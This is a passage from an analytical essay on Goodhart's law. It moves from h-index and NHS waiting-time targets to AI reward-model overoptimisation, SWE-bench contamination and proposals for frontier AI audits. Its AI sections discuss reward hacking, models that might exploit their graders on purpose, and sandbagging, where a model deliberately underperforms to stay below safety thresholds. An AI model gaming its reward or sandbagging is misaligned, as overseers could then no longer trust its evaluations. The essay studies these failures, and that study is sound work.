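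Koltun and Hafner propose that a change in authorship caused the decline. Large physics collaborations list every member as an author of every paper, so thousands of people get full credit for the same citations. Highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. These extreme cases do not fully explain the decline, which persisted when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors. When they divided each paper's citations among its authors, the resulting index did not decline. Across all fields, its τ was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, while the ordinary h-index's τ fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

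This study is weak evidence for the common claim that the h-index is an example of Goodhart's law. Some scientists may well have added their names to papers to raise their score. But particle accelerators need thousands of people whether or not anyone counts citations, and other citation measures declined too. The zero also applies only among physicists already at the top of their field, who differ less, which makes any ranking less informative. The case resembles the failure of M3, where a regularity depended on a background condition that nobody had thought to measure.

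### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

The best evidence of improvement comes from the same regime that Bevan and Hood criticised. In 2000 the English government announced that by March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for a planned hospital admission, then lowered the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999, kept a 12-month limit but did not publish each hospital's performance or threaten managers.

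*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, working paper 2008, journal version 2010) used Scotland as a control. It subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits over the same years (a method called difference-in-differences) to remove whatever affected both countries. On this measure, the policy cut the average wait by 13 days. The longest waits fell most, by 55 days at the 90th percentile (the wait that only a tenth of patients exceed), while the shortest waits rose by about a day. Planned admissions increased by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, and emergency admissions did not suffer.

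England's gain is relative to Scotland, where waits got longer. Once the model allows for a trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by about 12 days in Scotland and hardly changed in England. The result therefore depends on assuming that English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. That is plausible, because Wales and Northern Ireland followed the Scottish pattern.

Two other studies found an effect in the same direction. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) got different results from published and unpublished data, but in both the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales. The main difference between the two after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. An earlier version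 of the study also found that the English regime reduced waits.

Death rates after admission did not rise in England, and they fell relative to Scotland. The relative fall included emergency heart-attack patients, whom a target for planned operations is unlikely to have saved, so other things in the two countries had probably changed as well. Within England, Propper and colleagues found no link between the pressure on a hospital and its death rates, which suggests that the targets did no great harm but not that they made care safer.

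The four-hour emergency target is harder to study because it applied to every hospital in England and nobody had collected systematic waiting times before it came into force in 2004. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) instead used the large spike at four hours in a graph of how long patients stayed. They estimated the smooth curve they would expect without the target and compared it with the real one. Patients affected by the target left 21 minutes sooner on average, and 14 per cent fewer of them died within 30 days.

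In their 2019 draft, Gruber and colleagues found that some patients whom doctors would otherwise have kept past four hours left before the limit, on average 59 minutes sooner. They checked whether doctors had hurried the healthier patients, which would make a comparison of death rates misleading, and found little difference between these patients and others in their recorded characteristics. The effect on deaths shrank to 3 per cent after a year. Doctors also admitted more people to wards, often as placeholders who received little further treatment, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

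The extra admissions do not seem to explain the lives saved. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and they did not fall more where the target had caused more admissions. The researchers concede in their VoxEU summary that this comparison is not causal. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat every spike as proof of cheating. The spike in the ambulance figures came from staff rewriting the times, but much of the spike in emergency departments came from patients who really had left sooner.

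### What decides the outcome

This evidence contradicts the claim that a measure always fails once it becomes a target. Waiting times became targets with severe penalties, yet they remained a usable measure of how long people waited, although they made performance look better than it was.

A measure is much more likely to fail as a target when the number is easier to change than the performance. Ambulance services supplied their own records, so they could make a late response look punctual by editing one. Universities likewise set and mark their own assessments and classify their own degrees. Bevan and Hood recommended independent checks of the data, random visits and some uncertainty about what the assessors would measure. They expected these to reduce gaming but not end it.

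It also matters how close the measure is to what people want. A shorter wait is good for a patient in itself, and in an emergency it may save a life. A high h-index is only a sign of good work, so it can rise while the work stays the same. But even a worthwhile target can do harm through what it leaves out, as it did to the eye department's follow-up patients.

Propper and colleagues suggested three reasons why the waiting-time targets worked: most staff agreed that long waits were a problem, the government announced the limits years ahead, and hospitals received more money. The early announcement probably also helped because English hospitals knew the limit would fall to six months however well they did, so they had nothing to gain by being slow. Soviet factory managers, by contrast, had a reason to hold back because planners based next year's target on this year's output.

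Strathern's graded sentence, "the more" and "the poorer", holds up better, although it is true only if more than half of students already get a 2.1. The hospital figures show a similar pattern. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the percentage of its waiting patients who would breach the limit unless it treated them within three months. For each extra percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more, so that their waiting time stopped counting. Some of the removals were probably legitimate corrections to the list, but greater pressure brought both more treatment and a less trustworthy list.

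## What does the sentence show when it is applied to AI?

AI researchers apply Strathern's sentence mainly to training and evaluation. In training, developers build a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This makes the score, a proxy for human approval, the target of training. In evaluation, developers score and compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A benchmark becomes a target when developers compete for the top score.

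Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, made an early attempt to split the law into mechanisms:

- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors in the measure.
- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes and thereby changes the relation.
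- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure.

The failure of M3 was mostly causal, and the editing of ambulance times was adversarial. Strathern's example of the 2.1, a grade that too many students receive, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories, because a grade can stay accurate while it stops separating students. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair, because selecting on a noisy measure gives disappointing results even if nobody is trying to control anything.

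### Training against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this kind of training goes wrong in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They open with Strathern's wording but credit the law's modern formulation to Hoskin. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised answers against those models, and tracked the gold score.

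The simplest method they used is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more pressure on the proxy. Gao and colleagues expressed that pressure as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

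R = d(a − bd)

where a is the initial rate of gain and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. Take the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1. The true reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the chosen answers are no better than the starting model's.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of choosing among its answers, followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell. These curves fit Strathern's sentence about the 2.1, which describes a gradual decline, much better than her headline. They also show something she left out, which is that pursuing the target improves results before it harms them. Larger reward models had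 a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer.

Noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point on the proxy still brings half a point of true quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

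El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, started from Strathern's sentence and defined two forms of the law mathematically. The law is weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how often very large errors occur. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, because a search for extreme scores tends to find the extreme errors.

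Eliminating the separate reward model does not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. They found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when they used another model's verdicts to measure true quality.

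More recent work has made it less clear how developers can tell when to stop. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared three sizes of one model family under a training method without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At similar distances from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, the middle size over-optimised severely while the smaller and larger ones did not immediately collapse, so a safe distance for one model may be unsafe for another. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analysed a softer selection rule, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. Its theory implies that some intermediate degree of softness works best when the reward model makes errors.

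Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tied the limit to the amount of preference data. If people have made M comparisons between pairs of answers, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains little and may do harm. Extra data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and √log M fitted the results closely. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

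The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses such scaling laws to argue that reward hacking (its term for gaming by a model) is a "structural instability" of training on proxies. The curves support a milder claim, that there is a limit which moves outward with better reward models and more data. They may also understate the problem, because both Gao's and Aouad's teams used a model in place of people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the ratings people give and what they want.

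### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Each problem gives a model a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and hidden tests determine whether the change passes.

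In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It gave two reasons, faulty tests and exposure in training, which push scores in opposite directions. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Faulty tests push scores down. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case the tests called a new function by a name the problem had not given, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score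 about 84 per cent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

Exposure to the problems in training raises scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem did not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a project's release notes.

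Only exposure to the answers looks like Goodhart's law, and even that could happen without anyone aiming at the benchmark, since a developer who trained on public code for ordinary reasons would still have picked them up. The faulty tests were there before the benchmark became a target. OpenAI's case is therefore a weaker illustration of Strathern's sentence than it first appears. It fits her example of the 2.1 better, because the top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months and the benchmark could no longer reliably separate the best models, though nothing in the audit implies that it could not separate strong models from weak ones.

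OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Since 80.3 and 30 add up to about 110, at least a tenth of the tasks must have been both broken and passed. A model could pass a broken task because some tests accepted incomplete fixes, and because it could sometimes guess a hidden requirement.

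### Whether a spoiled score counts against ability

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use Strathern's sentence and the story of SWE-bench Verified in arguing that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because human thought belongs to a class of complex systems that no model can capture. High benchmark scores look like evidence to the contrary, so they argue that exposure, bad tests and tuning for the test have made the scores unreliable.

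Exposure to the test weakens a high score as evidence of ability, but doesn't make it evidence against ability. Suppose that 90 per cent of models with some ability get a high score, and only 10 per cent of models without it do. An able model is then nine times as likely to get a high score as a model without the ability. If exposure raises the second figure to 80 per cent, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and a high score provides almost no evidence of ability. It would count against ability only if models without the ability got high scores more often than models with it.

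Landgrebe and Smith concede that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence but do not "by themselves supply an empirical case against its possibility". They still predict that properly protected tests will show machines failing on material "absent from their training material".

That prediction fits poorly with another of their concessions, that models still have some success, though less, on tests designed to limit prior exposure. Some of these tests use only tasks that appeared after a model's training data ends, so the model is much less likely to have seen the answers.

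Such results do not refute Landgrebe and Smith's deeper thesis, which is about open-ended environments that keep changing. But their main argument there is that good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance in new conditions, and the lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible.

### Auditees and optimisers

Strathern was most interested in how people change what they do when they know they are being assessed. Much of what AI researchers call Goodhart's law lacks this feature, since an optimiser need not know that it is being assessed. In best-of-n selection, for example, the language model that writes the answers never changes, yet the true reward can still fall as n grows. Of the mechanisms Manheim and Garrabrant list, only the adversarial one involves someone who responds to the measure.

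The developers are much more like Strathern's academics. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. These companies were deliberately using best-of-n selection, and part of the winning score will be luck.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, modelled how people in this position divide their effort. A researcher spends a share e on work that would survive careful checking and the rest on looking good. Reviewers check properly with probability q and otherwise rely on superficial signs of quality. The researcher's expected score is

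f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f(e) is the return on real work and γ is the return on appearances. As an invented example, let f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 3. If reviewers check 90 per cent of papers, the best choice is to put 85 per cent of one's effort into real work. At 50 per cent checked, that falls to 25 per cent, and at one third or less it falls to nothing.

You et al. expect AI to cause such a collapse in peer review by making plausible papers easy to produce while the capacity to check them stays fixed. That capacity may not stay fixed, since AI can also check papers, and they recommend using it to do so. Their model does clarify that the ambulance services could edit their times because few people were checking.

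A model would be more like an auditee if it could work out how its grader judges answers and exploit that on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Reward models as auditors

*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026), an essay by a Scale AI researcher and a professor of English, applies the audit thesis itself to AI. It calls language models the "newest province" of Power's audit society and describes a reward model as an auditor that reduces a piece of writing to one number. It treats safety benchmarks and the documents that accompany a new model as rituals that reassure outsiders. It also cites a history that traces benchmarking in machine learning to government funders who wanted to know what their grants had bought.

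They object mainly that an optimiser can calculate how improbable a phrase is but not whether it is a mistake or an invention, so training suppresses both and language becomes uniform. Their best evidence is a study by Wenger and Kenett, who gave creativity tests to 22 models. Individually, the models' answers scored as well as people's, but they were far more alike. Telling the models to be bold and offering a $200 prize raised the scores but did not widen the range of answers. As with the crowded 2.1, each result may be good, and the problem appears only when someone compares them.

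Hua and Raley's argument overreaches in places. They write that a fabricated legal citation and an invented unicorn are "indistinguishable" to the mathematics of training. But, as they explain, a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can reward a unicorn in a story and penalise a false citation in a legal brief. They also say that benchmarks have become the target and that twelve institutions set them, because datasets from those twelve account for more than half of all dataset use in the field. This shows that dataset use is concentrated, but not that the benchmarks have stopped measuring anything.

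Hua and Raley concede that optimisation works where a program can check the answer, as with a proof or a piece of code. This limits their thesis to writing and other work without an agreed test of success. Even there, the analogy with audit is loose when the auditee is a model. It is closer for the users they describe, who learn to drop their own phrasing and write prompts in whatever form the system rewards. Those users would be auditees in Strathern's sense, but Hua and Raley offer little evidence of how many people do this.

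### Auditing AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in the ordinary sense. Independent experts would get access to confidential information at the leading AI companies, verify the companies' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against agreed standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

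They name Goodhart's law as a risk, since companies may optimise for whatever the auditors measure, and they fear that audits will become "procedural box-ticking". Their remedies resemble those Bevan and Hood recommended for hospitals. Auditors would choose their own metrics and keep test questions private, and companies would promise not to train on those questions. Auditors would also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to stay below a safety threshold, much as Soviet factory managers had a reason to hold back.

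Strathern would recognise other parts of the plan. Auditors would assess a company's governance and "safety culture", much as the Research Assessment Exercise gave credit for a good research culture. A new body would audit the auditors, and Power had already listed audits of auditing systems in the 1990s. One suggested indicator of audit quality is whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If agreement became a target, auditors could meet it by all using the same checklist.

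English hospitals gamed their figures when few people checked them, which is still a reason to prefer the proposal to letting companies report on themselves. These audits are mainly meant to check companies' claims. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the gap exists regardless.

Who carries out the audits may matter as much as the rules. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines audits of online platforms related to recent European and British laws. It warns that traditional auditing firms might eliminate ambitious methods through standardisation, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms could subcontract to AI specialists, an arrangement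 that worried Terzis and colleagues.

Power raises a different concern in *Auditability in the digital age* (2026), an essay he describes as a set of provocations. He argues that auditors must use algorithms because the organisations they audit run on them. An audit could then become one more app attached to the auditee's systems, with no independent evidence behind it. The human auditor would be left to look after models that nobody fully understands. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so their plan carries the same risk.

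OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a small example of such a mixture. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. Software engineers reviewed the same 286 separately and classed 249 as broken. They were also more than twice as likely to identify lax tests as the main fault, so their review added information. But no human checked the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.
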